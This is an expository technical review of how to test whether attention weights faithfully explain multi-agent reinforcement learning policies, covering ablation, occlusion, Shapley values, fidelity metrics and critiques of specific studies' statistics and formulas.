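An ablation test makes sense only if the attention weights help determine the agents' actions. In *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026) study agents that divide power and bandwidth among the services of a mobile network. They call their explanations faithful because the weights shown in the explanations are also used to choose actions. But a weight can be part of the computation and still have almost no effect, for instance if it multiplies a value vector near zero.

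Fatehi and colleagues also add a training term that rewards agreement between the attention weights and the gradient of the network's overall utility. This may well make the weights more informative, but agreement with the gradient is then no longer independent evidence. A check after training would need another measure, such as the effect of an ablation.

The simplest change to a trained policy is to make all the attention weights equal. Cutting a link is more selective, but researchers can do it in several ways, each of which gives the next layer a different input. The table uses the earlier example in which agent 1 gives teammates 2, 3 and 4 weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

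| Change | Weights on teammates 2, 3 and 4 | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.76, 0.33) |
| Make all weights equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Set the weight on teammate 2 to zero | 0, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.09, 0.33) |
| Set it to zero and rescale the rest | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | (0.27, 1.00) |
| Keep the weight but replace teammate 2's value with its average, here (0.6, 0) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.49, 0.33) |

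Rescaling the remaining weights after setting teammate 2's to zero triples the weights on teammates 3 and 4, so any change in agent 1's action may come from their increased influence rather than the loss of teammate 2's. Setting the weight to zero without rescaling avoids this but shrinks the attention output. Replacing teammate 2's value vector with its average over many episodes removes the information specific to the current timestep and leaves the other teammates' contributions unchanged.

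Even if replacing a policy's attention weights with equal ones ruins the team's performance, that doesn't show which preferences mattered. The policy might need to favour one leader, or just ignore dead teammates. A useful control is to swap in attention rows that the same policy produced at other moments. These rows are as sharp as usual but often favour the wrong teammates. If swapping them in hurts performance as much as equal weights do, the policy probably needs to attend to particular teammates, rather than just focus on any one of them.

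Occlusion changes the input instead of the attention layer. The researcher blanks teammate $j$'s information and measures how far agent $i$'s action probabilities move:

$$O_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| \pi_i(a \mid o) - \pi_i(a \mid o_{\setminus j}) \right|$$

Here $o$ is the full input and $o_{\setminus j}$ is the same input without teammate $j$'s information. In the earlier example, blanking the medic's information raises agent 1's probability of attacking from 0.60 to 0.75. If its probability of retreating falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and nothing else changes, then $O_{ij} = 0.15$. Repeating this for every pair gives a matrix with the same rows and columns as the attention matrix, so a researcher can compare the two. The measure doesn't include the sign of each change in probability, so it doesn't show which action the information favoured.

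Occluding teammate $j$ also measures the effect of information that bypasses the attention layer or reaches agent $i$ through a third agent, while cutting the link between them measures only the effect of what travels through that link. If occlusion has a large effect and cutting the link has almost none, agent $i$ probably gets $j$'s information by another route.

Both tests measure effects on one decision at a time. An agent that moves slightly differently changes what its teammates see next, so small effects can add up. Measuring the effect on the team's results also requires running whole episodes with the change in place.

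### Inputs the policy has never met

An ablation may give a trained network inputs unlike any in its training, and the network can behave erratically on such inputs. Fan and colleagues' robot model, which both chooses actions and predicts what each camera will see, illustrates this risk. The model reserves a set of input tokens for the predictions. When Fan and colleagues removed these tokens after training, relay success fell from 95% to 0%.

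Yet when Fan and colleagues kept the tokens and skipped the computation that turns them into a finished prediction, success stayed similar on all eight tasks. They also trained a version that kept the tokens but earned no credit for accurate video predictions during team training, which follows a warm-up on single robots. It still reached 91% on the relay, so that task doesn't depend much on predicting the video well. Fan and colleagues conclude that the tokens act as a shared space where the model computes the team's actions. They also point out that every training sample had included the tokens, so part of the collapse after removing them could be a reaction to an unfamiliar input. Removing the tokens can't separate these two explanations.

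Blanking a teammate with zeros carries a similar risk. If the environment also uses zeros for a dead teammate, occlusion makes the teammate look dead to agent 1. Agent 1 may then retreat, and the researcher would be measuring its response to a death rather than its use of the teammate's information. Zeros are less of a problem in the railway study. Each company always sees zeros in place of its competitors' private sales figures, so the network has learned from zeros throughout training. A separate input identifies the operator of each service, which lets the network distinguish a hidden figure from a service that sold no tickets.

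A researcher can reduce the problem in three ways:

- Use the teammate's average vector, which is usually closer to familiar inputs than zeros are. However, an average can still be impossible. The average of a teammate on the left and one on the right is a teammate in the middle, where there may be a wall.
- Copy the teammate's observation from a similar moment in another episode. The observation is then realistic by itself, although it may not fit with what the other agents see.
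- Blank teammates at random during training, so that the policy learns to act without them. This changes the policy, so the result no longer describes the team that the researcher first wanted to explain.

If several replacements rank the teammates in the same order, the ranking is less likely to come from one strange input.

### Links that cover for each other

Redundant links can cause the opposite error, where an ablation makes an important link look unimportant. When the two scouts report the same enemy, cutting either link alone doesn't change what agent 1 does, but cutting both does.

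Testing links in combination reveals this. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average how much a member adds across all the orders in which a group could form. If the report is worth 1, each scout adds 1 when it joins before the other and 0 when it joins after, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. This takes many more tests, since an agent with nine teammates has only nine links to cut one at a time but $2^9 = 512$ sets of links to keep.

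*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) compared two ways of measuring how much each agent contributes to a team of language-model agents. In one office-work benchmark, two agents had the same job, and the second added nothing to the full team. Removing agents one at a time gave most of them a score near zero, while Shapley values credited them for what they contributed to smaller teams. The rank correlation between the two methods was only 0.10 to 0.50 on this benchmark, compared with 0.66 to 0.82 averaged over all the paper's benchmarks.

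Redundancy is a particular problem when testing for roles, because agents with the same job are the most likely to substitute for one another. If a team has two medics, ablating one at a time could make it look as if the team needs no medics, because the other can cover. Ablating both together avoids this, but it requires a proposed grouping before the test.

### How well raw weights predict a policy's response

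Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested whether attention weights identify the links that a finished policy uses. They trained teams of three, four and five agents on three simulated tasks:

- In Blind Navigation, each agent has to reach its own goal without hitting the others. It knows its own position, velocity and goal.
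- In Blind Passage, the team crosses a wall through a narrow corridor in formation.
- In Blind Discovery, the team searches for a landmark, and at least two agents have to reach it at the same time.

The agents cannot sense one another, so they depend on communication. They share parameters, and each policy has a single GATv2 layer in which every agent attends to all agents, including itself. The attention weights therefore affect actions, and no earlier attention layer has mixed the agents' information.

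Kailas and colleagues compared three explanation methods, each of which gives every link a number between 0 and 1. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights as these numbers. GNNExplainer searches for numbers that preserve as much information as possible about the policy's output, with a penalty that pushes each number towards 0 or 1. GraphMask keeps or drops each link entirely, and searches for the fewest links that leave the output nearly unchanged.

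Let $F(G)$ be the policy's output with all links intact, $G_S$ the links as the explanation scales them, and $G \setminus G_S$ what remains after subtracting the explanation. Thus, a link with 0.8 in the explanation has 0.2 in the remainder. Kailas and colleagues use four measures:

$$\text{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|$$

$$\text{Fid}_\Delta = \text{Fid}_+ - \text{Fid}_-, \qquad \text{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\text{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big)$$

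Positive fidelity, $\text{Fid}_+$, measures how much the output changes when the links in the explanation are removed. It should be high, which indicates that the links are necessary. Negative fidelity, $\text{Fid}_-$, measures how much the output changes when only those links remain, and it should be low if they are sufficient. Delta fidelity combines the two. Unfaithfulness, GEF, also compares the original output with the output from the explanation alone, but treats both as probability distributions. It is 0 when the distributions match and approaches 1 as they diverge.

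Kailas and colleagues averaged these measures over every time step of 50 episodes for each setting. GNNExplainer tended to have the highest delta fidelity, followed by the raw weights and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, the raw weights did marginally better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and worse in the other four. So raw attention was a usable guide for ordinary policies, but not consistently the best one.

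They then trained new policies with a penalty on attention entropy, which pushes each agent to concentrate its weight on fewer others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{PPO} + \lambda H(\alpha)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{PPO}$ is the usual training loss, and $\lambda$ was 10 for Navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. In these policies, the raw weights outperformed GNNExplainer and GraphMask on delta fidelity and unfaithfulness for every task and team size. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask's unfaithfulness decreased, but its delta fidelity barely changed because its negative fidelity improved while its positive fidelity worsened.

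Most measures of task performance changed little, although there were exceptions:

| Task and measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, four agents: reward | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| Passage, four agents: agents reaching their goals | 69% | 100% |
| Passage, four agents: episodes without collisions between agents | 58% | 32% |
| Discovery, three agents: steps to finish | 112 | 145 |
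| Discovery, four agents: steps to finish | 95 | 135 |

With four agents in Passage, the penalty seems to have produced a different strategy, in which more agents arrive but they collide more often. The Discovery results are less certain, because the standard deviations exceed 100 steps and the five-agent team finished slightly faster with the penalty.

Raw attention's advantage also shrank when Kailas and colleagues applied policies to larger teams than those used in training. At less familiar team sizes, GNNExplainer sometimes matched or beat raw attention.

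### Why the distance argument fails

Kailas and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the improvement. They measure the distance between an explanation made of raw weights and its remainder as

$$D = \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij} - (1 - \alpha_{ij})| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

and show that uniform weights give the smallest possible value. Uniform weights also have the highest entropy. From this they conclude that lowering entropy increases the distance, which should make the explanation both more necessary and more sufficient.

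A calculation that is not in the paper shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. In a team of four with self-attention, uniform weights of 0.25 give a distance of $D = 16 \times 0.5 = 8$. If the team instead splits into two perfect blocks, each agent gives 0.5 to itself, 0.5 to its partner and nothing to the other two. Each row then contributes $0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, so the distance is still 8 even though entropy has halved.

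The reason is that $D$ rises only when a weight exceeds one half. Each row sums to 1, so while every weight stays at or below 0.5, the row always contributes $N - 2$, where $N$ is the number of agents. In general,

$$D = N(N-2) + 4\sum_i \max\left(0,\; \max_j \alpha_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Kailas and colleagues note that the gradient of $D$ is zero close to uniform weights, and give this as a reason to train on entropy instead. But the region of zero gradient extends much further and includes the two perfect blocks.

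The distance can even be smaller when entropy is lower. In the table, all four agents have the same pattern of weights, though they may favour different teammates.

| Weights in each row | Entropy | $D$ | Delta fidelity in a simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 8 | −0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 11.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 8 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 16 | 1.00 |

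Entropy and $D$ both fall from the second row to the third. $D$ also does not depend on which agent receives the weight, so it is the same whether agents each give 0.7 to a partner with the same job or to one with a different job.

The last column suggests another reason for part of the measured improvement. The column is calculated for a policy that adds up its teammates' values, all equal to 1, in proportion to the attention weights. An explanation gives each link a number and multiplies the link's learned weight by it. The intact output is 1. With four links, and with every weight and explanation number equal to 0.25, keeping the explanation leaves $4 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, and removing it leaves 0.75. Delta fidelity is therefore $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.50$.

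In this simple policy, the weights describe each teammate's contribution exactly in all four rows. Delta fidelity still ranges from −0.50 to 1.00, because it is higher for numbers near 0 or 1. An entropy penalty moves attention weights towards 0 and 1, so it could raise delta fidelity without making the weights more accurate. GNNExplainer's own penalty moves its numbers in the same direction, which could have raised its delta fidelity in the ordinary policies.

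The experiment is still evidence even though the theory fails. In policies trained to concentrate their attention, the raw weights predicted the response to these changes better than two dedicated explainers did, across three tasks and three team sizes. It is less clear how much of the improvement over ordinary policies comes from more accurate weights. The result also concerns individual links between agents. Kailas and colleagues did not set out to find groups, and all the agents in Navigation have the same kind of job.

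### Which agents matter

Another family of methods scores whole agents instead of links. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, count an agent as important if the team's reward changes a lot when that agent acts at random. Trying every combination of agents and moments would take too long, so they train a second set of networks to choose whose actions to randomise at each step. The training rewards these networks for randomising as many agents as possible while keeping the team's reward close to normal. Agents that the networks rarely choose count as important.

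To check the scores, Chen and colleagues randomised the actions of the highest-scoring agent at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from randomising an agent picked at random. A ratio of 1 means the method does no better than chance. Their method achieved ratios between 1.22 and 4.34 on seven tasks from StarCraft, simulated football and a set of simple navigation games, and beat three alternatives on every task.

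One alternative method measured an agent's importance by its learned value, which is the kind of value a mixing network combines into the team's total. In a StarCraft battle with 27 marines, this method scored 0.94, slightly worse than a random choice. Values are not attention weights, but the result is a reason for caution about using a mixer's estimates to measure how much each agent matters when the team acts.

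Chen and colleagues' examples also show how an agent's importance differs from its role. In the football task, the important player was first the ball carrier, then the player running to receive the ball, and finally the shooter. In the battle with 27 marines, the important agents were the ones on the flanks, which spread out to surround the enemy. That may be a real division of labour among identical units, but the importance scores alone don't show it, because two agents can be equally important and do different jobs.

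Randomising an agent's actions and occluding it can also give different results. A medic may be essential to the team even if no teammate's decision depends on information from it. Randomising the medic's actions would make it look important, but occluding it would not. A scout that stands still and reports enemies could produce the opposite result, because random movements might hardly affect what it sees. Attention weights concern information passing between agents, so occlusion is usually the fairer comparison. Random actions can also be worse than no contribution, for example when a football player kicks the ball towards its own goal.

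Lu and colleagues show that an ablation's results can depend heavily on how it is done. In one planning task with a coordinating agent in charge, importance was concentrated in a few agents when measured by removing agents (entropy 0.58 of the maximum). It was spread almost evenly when measured by replacing each agent's language model with a different one (0.93). Removal mainly identifies agents the system cannot run without, while replacement measures how much the choice of model matters in each position. They also had a language model judge what would happen if an agent were absent, and its answers often disagreed with the results of actually removing the agent.

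The result of an ablation also depends on which outcome is measured. In a team of medical agents, Lu and colleagues found that the ranking by diagnostic accuracy was nearly the reverse of the ranking by ethical reasoning. Replacing the model behind the specialist agent slightly reduced accuracy but improved ethics scores more than any other replacement did. These agents were language models, not policies with an attention matrix between agents, but the choice of outcome matters for any team because a link that affects survival may not affect speed.

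### Cutting within groups and between groups

A researcher can test a proposed grouping by comparing the effects of cutting links inside the groups and cutting links between them, as long as both cuts remove the same total weight. In the earlier block example, each agent gives 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two, so the links inside the groups have four times as much weight as those between them. Cutting all the links inside the groups would probably do more damage than cutting all the links between them, but so might cutting any other set of links with 80% of the weight.

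Suppose the researcher removes 0.2 from each side. Rescaling the row afterwards would spoil the comparison:

| Cut for agent 1 | Row after the cut | Row after rescaling | Share of attention moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 from its partner | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 from each of the other two | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

Rescaling the attention weights after a cut restores most of the weight removed from the partner, so the cut between groups ends up four times as large as the partner cut. Filling the missing share with the teammate's average value avoids this. The cuts still differ, because the partner cut removes 0.2 from one link and the cut between groups removes 0.1 from each of two. If the two teammates outside the group vary independently, their changes partly cancel, and the disturbance is typically only about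 70% as large. Removing 0.1 from the partner and, in a separate run, 0.1 from one agent outside the group equalizes the weight removed and the number of links. Value vectors can also differ in how much they vary, so the length of the resulting change in the attention output is a further check.

The researcher then compares how much each cut changes the action probabilities. If the cut inside the group has the larger effect, a partner's information matters more than one would expect from its weight alone, which supports the grouping. If the effects are equal, the researcher learns nothing about the policy from the boundary between the groups beyond where the weights are. If the cut between groups has the larger effect, the blocks are misleading, perhaps because agents with the same job share information that each already has.

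An ablation is a more specific test when it checks a prediction about behaviour. If two gunners attend to each other to choose the same target, cutting the link between them should make them shoot at different targets more often. Cutting a gunner's link to a medic should not have that effect, but might make the gunner move out of the medic's reach. Either failure could lower the team's reward, so a fall in reward would not distinguish them.

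The researcher also needs to repeat the test with the agents grouped differently and, because a small team has few possible groupings, in several training runs. As with the within-role share, the proposed groups have to come from behaviour or other episodes.

The railway study includes an ablation with a similar structure, although its groups are companies rather than roles. Before the attention layer, information passes between train services along three types of link. Coordination links join services of the same company, competition links join rival services in the same market, and connectivity links join services between which passengers could change trains. The researchers removed one type at a time and retrained the system. Revenue fell most without competition links and least without coordination links, although coordination links were 61% of all links in the smaller market. The network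 averages the information from each type of link separately, so coordination links did not automatically have more influence because there were more of them.

The attention weights in the same system suggest the opposite emphasis, because each company attends mainly to its own services. The two results are compatible because the competition links have already added information about rivals to a train's vector by the time its company attends to it. Reading only the attention matrix would therefore lead an observer to underestimate how much the companies' prices depend on one another.

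## When the roles are known, do the weights recover them?

Observers who infer roles from attention weights usually can't check their inferences against known roles. They can in Hong's study, because Hong chose the roles in advance and gave them to the networks as labels. The attention layer can therefore base its weights directly on each agent's role, which makes this a favourable case for reading roles from weights.

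### Three roles and five versions

One of the two tasks is a StarCraft battle adapted from *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in AI. The benchmark normally randomises each team's units and starting positions so that agents cannot just memorise a sequence of actions. Hong's version keeps the numbers of each role equal. The three-agent team has one Marine as Strike (the ranged attacker), one Marauder as Vanguard (the front line) and one Medivac as Support. Its three opponents include no Support unit.

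In the other task, three agents with the same role names capture and hold zones on a 15 by 15 grid in the MiniGrid environment. Individual reward makes up 80% of what each agent receives, and the team's average reward makes up the other 20%.

Hong trained five versions of the StarCraft team five times each, with a different random seed for each run. The seed is the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the chance events in training. Three versions use attention, and in two of those a mixing layer first passes information between the two allies' tokens. The remaining two versions use a plain network, which receives all the features as one long list. The margins in the table are standard deviations across runs.

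| Version | Mixing layer | Role labels | Policies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | One per role | 79.4% ± 3.3 |
| Attention without the mixing layer | No | Yes | One per role | 65.6% ± 10.4 |
| Attention without labels | Yes | No | One shared | 65.4% ± 8.7 |
| Plain network with labels | – | Yes | One per role | 48.0% ± 15.5 |
| Plain network without labels | – | No | One per role | 46.4% ± 4.9 |

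The version without labels won 14.0 percentage points less often than the full system. Because its agents also shared one policy instead of having separate ones, Hong treats the 14.0 points as an upper bound on the effect of the labels. That is correct only if sharing a policy doesn't help the team. But Hong points out that a shared network gets three times as much data per parameter, which could well help. If sharing added 6 points, for example, removing the labels would have lowered the win rate by 20. Separating the two effects would take one more version, either with labels and a shared policy or with separate policies and no labels.

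The plain networks do allow a clean comparison, since both have one policy per role. Labels made a difference of only 1.6 points, which is within the noise. The separate policies already assign the roles, so this result doesn't show that roles are useless for the task.

Attention seems to matter more than labels. The full system's win rate was 31.4 points higher than that of the plain network with labels. Some of that gap may come from empty input slots, which the attention layer ignores but the plain network has to process. Hong tried several ways of filling those slots, and the best raised the plain network's win rate by 10.7 points, about a third of the gap.

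### The role-routing matrix

For the full system, Hong averaged the attention weights by role over all five runs.

| Attending role | Weight on Strike | Weight on Vanguard | Weight on Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 ± 0.072 | 0.527 ± 0.072 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 ± 0.203 | – | 0.435 ± 0.203 |
| Support | 0.633 ± 0.200 | 0.367 ± 0.200 | – |

Each agent has two allies, so an agent with no preference would give 0.5 to each. Strike gives slightly more attention to Support, as Hong predicted. Vanguard and Support both give more attention to Strike, and Hong suggests that they follow the unit that drives the fighting. The column for Strike adds up to 1.20, only mildly above the 1.00 that even attention would give.

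Hong's expectation that Support would spread its attention most evenly also fails in this matrix, where Support has the least even row and Strike the most even. This expectation was not one of the four that the paper formally tests. The margins suggest that the result is not just an effect of averaging, since in a typical run Strike's weights were within about 0.08 of an even split, while Support's were about 0.24 away from it.

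Someone who tried to name the roles using only the matrix and Hong's descriptions of the three jobs would wrongly identify the agent with the most even row as Support.

The rows also come from three different networks, because the full system has one policy per role. Within each network, the agent's own role label is the same in every battle. The rows could therefore differ because the networks trained separately on different units, even if none of them uses its own label. The labels of the two allies do differ within a network. Hong ruled out a preference for a particular input slot by reversing the order of the allies.

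### Three runs and five runs

In an earlier version of the analysis, based on three runs, Strike attended mainly to Vanguard. With five runs, Strike favoured Support on average and in four of the five individual runs. Hong warns in the abstract that noise in a few runs "can manufacture apparent strategic divergence", and on the conference poster dismisses routing claims based on only three seeds.

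Probability supports the warning. If Strike had no tendency either way, three runs would all agree with a prediction one time in eight, so even a perfect result from three runs is weak evidence. At least four of five runs would agree 19% of the time. Hong also trained teams of nine, where Strike again favoured Support in four of five runs. Across all ten runs, eight or more would agree by chance about 5% of the time, so the preference is plausible but not firmly established.

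The averages are no firmer. For five runs, the standard error (the uncertainty in the average) is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$.

| Attending role | Distance from an even split | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.8 |
| Vanguard | 0.065 | 0.091 | 0.7 |
| Support | 0.133 | 0.089 | 1.5 |

With five runs, the ratio would have to reach about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 0.05 level. None of the three roles has an average preference distinguishable from an even split in these runs.

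In a typical single run, however, Vanguard gave about 0.7 of its attention to one ally and 0.3 to the other, and which ally it favoured varied between runs. An observer who saw only one trained team could attribute this clear preference to Vanguard's role, even though another team with the same roles, labels and architecture might show the opposite preference.

Few studies have enough runs to notice this. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers and found that most used few independent training runs, which they consider a concern for statistical claims. A third of the papers had no proper measure of uncertainty, so Hong is better than much of the field in this respect. The instability also occurs in language models. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*,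 found that attention patterns in the middle layers are the hardest to match between runs that differ only in their seed.

The random seed seems to affect the weights more than the battlefield situation does. Hong compared the weights when allies stood close together and when they were spread out, and recorded the largest change for each role. This change averaged 0.024 for Strike, 0.066 for Vanguard and 0.074 for Support. For Vanguard and Support, the standard deviation between runs is about three times as large. Hong had predicted that Vanguard's weights would change most with formation, but counts the result as a tie between Vanguard and Support.

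### Same roles, opposite preference

Removing the mixing layer reversed Strike's preference. Without it, Strike gave 0.751 of its attention to Vanguard and 0.249 to Support, and favoured Vanguard in four of five runs. The task, roles and labels were the same as in the full system.

Hong concludes that the attention layer alone is enough to produce concentrated weights, while the mixing layer influences which pair of roles they concentrate on. This reading is reasonable, though Hong notes that removing a layer also makes the network smaller. Strike may use much the same information in both versions, because with the mixing layer it could learn about Vanguard through Support's token. The weights could then reverse without a matching change in what Strike relies on. The weights from the version without the mixing layer are easier to interpret, and they contradict the prediction.

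Occlusion could help settle this. If, in both versions, blanking Vanguard's information changed Strike's actions more than blanking Support's did, Strike would depend more on Vanguard in both teams despite their opposite weights.

### A concentration score that is mostly zeros

Hong's main claim is that attention produces much more concentrated role patterns than a plain network does. The evidence is a concentration score, the standard deviation of the matrix entries. The score is 0.246 for the full system and 0.055 for the plain network with labels, a ratio Hong reports as 4.5. Hong writes that the score is zero when attention is uniform.

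The published matrix doesn't support that description of the score. The following calculations are not in the paper or on the poster. The matrix has nine cells, but the three on the diagonal are always zero because no agent attends to itself. Each row sums to 1, so the average over all nine cells is 1/3. If $v$ is the variance of the six cells off the diagonal, the standard deviation of all nine is

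$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{2}{3}v}$$

Under perfectly uniform attention, $v = 0$, but $C$ is still 0.236. The published weights give $v = 0.0075$, so $C = 0.246$, which matches the reported score. The three zeros account for almost all of that score.

The formula on Hong's poster differs in that it takes the standard deviation only over off-diagonal cells. It would indeed be zero under uniform attention, but it gives 0.087 when applied to the published matrix.

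| Matrix | All nine cells | Six cells off the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 0.236 | 0 |
| Full system, StarCraft | 0.246 | 0.087 |
| Full system, MiniGrid | 0.252 | 0.11 |
| Attention without the mixing layer | 0.286 | 0.20 |
| Each agent attends to one ally only | 0.471 | 0.500 |

The last-column values for MiniGrid and the version without the mixing layer come from inverting the formula and assume that Hong calculated all the scores the same way. Hong calls 0.286 comparable to 0.246, but in the corrected values, which exclude the zeros, the version without the mixing layer is more than twice as concentrated as the full system.

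Hong also could not have got 0.246 by applying the poster's formula to each run separately and then averaging the five results. That average would be larger than 0.087, because different allies get more weight in different runs and averaging the matrices first cancels some of these differences. But the margins in the published matrix limit it to about 0.21. Of these calculations, only the one with the three zeros matches.

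The plain network's 0.055 is harder to reconstruct. That network has no attention weights, so Hong measured how strongly its preferred action responds to small changes in each input and built a substitute matrix from these gradients. If that matrix had a zero diagonal and rows that sum to 1, its score could not be below 0.236. A score of 0.055 therefore means that Hong calculated it differently in at least one respect:

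- If the rows sum to 1 and the score leaves out the diagonal, the matching figure for the full system is 0.087. The ratio is then 1.6, and Hong's prediction of a ratio of at least 2 fails.
- If the rows don't sum to 1, the score depends on the overall size of the gradients. Doubling every gradient would double the score without making the pattern any more concentrated, so a ratio between the two systems would mean little.

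Hong reports that two other measures, one of them based on entropy, rank the systems in the same order. That order may well be right, since 0.087 is also larger than 0.055. But attention in the averaged matrix is barely concentrated. The entropies of the Strike, Vanguard and Support rows are 99.8%, 98.8% and 94.8% of the maximum for two allies.

### The correlation of 0.976

Hong also compared attention with occlusion, replacing each ally's token with zeros. The two matrices had a correlation of 0.655, which rose to 0.976 after Hong rescaled each row to sum to 1. The zero diagonal could again account for much of this correlation, which would otherwise be strong evidence that the weights are faithful.

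Neuroscientists have had the same problem when comparing matrices of brain activity. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) shows in a simulation that including the diagonal can produce convincing correlations between unrelated data. The paper recommends leaving the diagonal out of any comparison between two matrices.

The paper doesn't specify whether Hong did so. If the zeros were included, and if the two matrices have the same variance $v$ off the diagonal, the overall correlation is

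$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{2}{3}\,c\,v}{\frac{1}{18} + \frac{2}{3}\,v}$$

where $c$ is the correlation off the diagonal. This calculation, too, is not in the paper. With the published value of $v$, it gives:

| Agreement off the diagonal ($c$) | Correlation over all nine cells ($r$) |
|---|---|
| −1 (opposite preferences) | 0.83 |
| 0 (no agreement) | 0.92 |
| 0.71 | 0.976 |
| 1 (same preferences) | 1.00 |

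Even if occlusion pointed to the opposite ally in every row, the correlation would be 0.83. Assuming equal variance, the reported 0.976 would correspond to an agreement of 0.71 between the numbers that can vary. If the occlusion matrix were almost uniform instead, $r$ could reach about 0.96 with no agreement.

When a row has two allies and sums to 1, the weight on one ally determines the weight on the other, so each matrix contains only three free numbers, one per role. If the three preferences in one matrix were random draws from a normal distribution, their agreement would be 0.71 or more about 14% of the time. If Hong did exclude the diagonal, the true agreement is 0.976, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the result is much stronger. A correlation calculated across all five runs would also rest on more than three numbers.

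The lower figure of 0.655 isn't necessarily a cleaner measure. Before rescaling, some rows of the occlusion matrix can be much larger than others because some agents react more strongly to any missing ally. Suppose there are three agents whose rows total 1, 2 and 6, and each agent reacts equally to losing either ally. If attention is also uniform, neither matrix shows a preference between allies, but their correlation is still 0.63 when the zero diagonals are included.

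Setting an ally's token to zero also erases its role label, which every living ally had in training. The missing label, rather than the loss of the ally's position or health, may explain part of the change in the agent's actions. Hong could separate the two effects by keeping the label and zeroing only the other features.

The occlusion results do support one of Hong's claims about the plain network. In teams of nine, blanking an ally disturbed that network far more than the full system, and the ally with the largest effect varied from run to run rather than depending on role. This shows that the plain network lacked a stable role pattern, but it doesn't show that the attention weights identify one correctly.

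### Teams whose roles are unknown

Hong notes that the results cover three roles and one StarCraft race, that the MiniGrid analysis has only three runs, and that the concentration and occlusion measures are heuristic. For teams without predefined roles, Hong recommends combining the attention layer with a separate method for discovering roles. On that view, the weights show how known roles relate to one another but don't identify the roles.

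The results support that division of work. Two versions of the same team had opposite preferences despite having the same roles. An observer who learned from one version that attackers attend to medics would misidentify the attackers in the other by applying that rule. Any such rule would need rechecking for each architecture, and because runs vary, one trained team is not enough to establish it.

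The three-agent team can't be used to test whether weights reveal groups, because no two agents share a role. The nine-agent team could be, since it has three agents in each role. Hong examined the weights between different roles at that size and reports that the pattern persisted, although the differences shrank with more allies. The nine-agent team won only 11.0% of its battles, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points. Policies trained in teams of three won 22.4% when they controlled nine units without further training. Because the nine-agent team usually lost, the pattern may reflect how the network processes labels more than a successful division of labour.

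The version without labels is the closest to a team with unknown roles, but Hong reports its win rate and no role-routing matrix. Hong would still know each unit's type, so the weights could be checked against it. A direct test would train nine agents without labels, cluster them by their weights, and compare the clusters with the three unit types and with records of what each agent did in battle.

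## Could something other than roles produce the pattern?

Suppose the attention weights between nine agents trained without role labels form three clear blocks, and the blocks match the agents' jobs. The jobs may still not be the cause, because agents with the same job often stand close together, belong to the same unit type and see the same enemies. Any of these could produce the blocks.

If all agents share an attention layer, two agents with identical input vectors give and receive the same weights unless a mask (a rule that sets certain weights to zero) treats them differently. For any block in the matrix, the researcher therefore has to find out which difference in inputs or masking produced it.

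### What separates identical agents

The same problem affects the agents' actions. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) illustrates it with the XOR game, in which two players each choose one of two actions and earn a reward only if their choices differ. If both run the same network on the same input and take the most probable action, they always choose the same action and fail, however long they train. If they each choose at random with even odds, they succeed half the time.

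Six established methods, including QMIX and MAPPO, had exactly these success rates, 0% and 50%. When three players must all choose different actions, random choice succeeds $3!/3^3 = 22\%$ of the time, and the same six methods scored 0% and 22%.

Identical agents can therefore have different roles only if something distinguishes them. Different starting positions are often enough. Random choices also work if the agents have memory. If each agent chooses between two actions at even odds, the chance that two identical agents make the same choices for five steps is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

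Patil and colleagues break the tie inside the attention layer. In their system, Diamond Attention, each agent draws a random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 at every time step and broadcasts it to the team. The layer then adds a mask to the scores before the softmax:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } r_j \geq r_i \\ -\infty & \text{if } r_j < r_i \end{cases}$$

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so each agent ignores teammates with lower numbers than its own. After training, the system succeeded in every round of both games. When the mask was removed, or replaced with random dropout of parts of the network, the system did no better than the six established methods. MAT, a transformer in which agents choose actions one after another in a fixed order, also solved both games.

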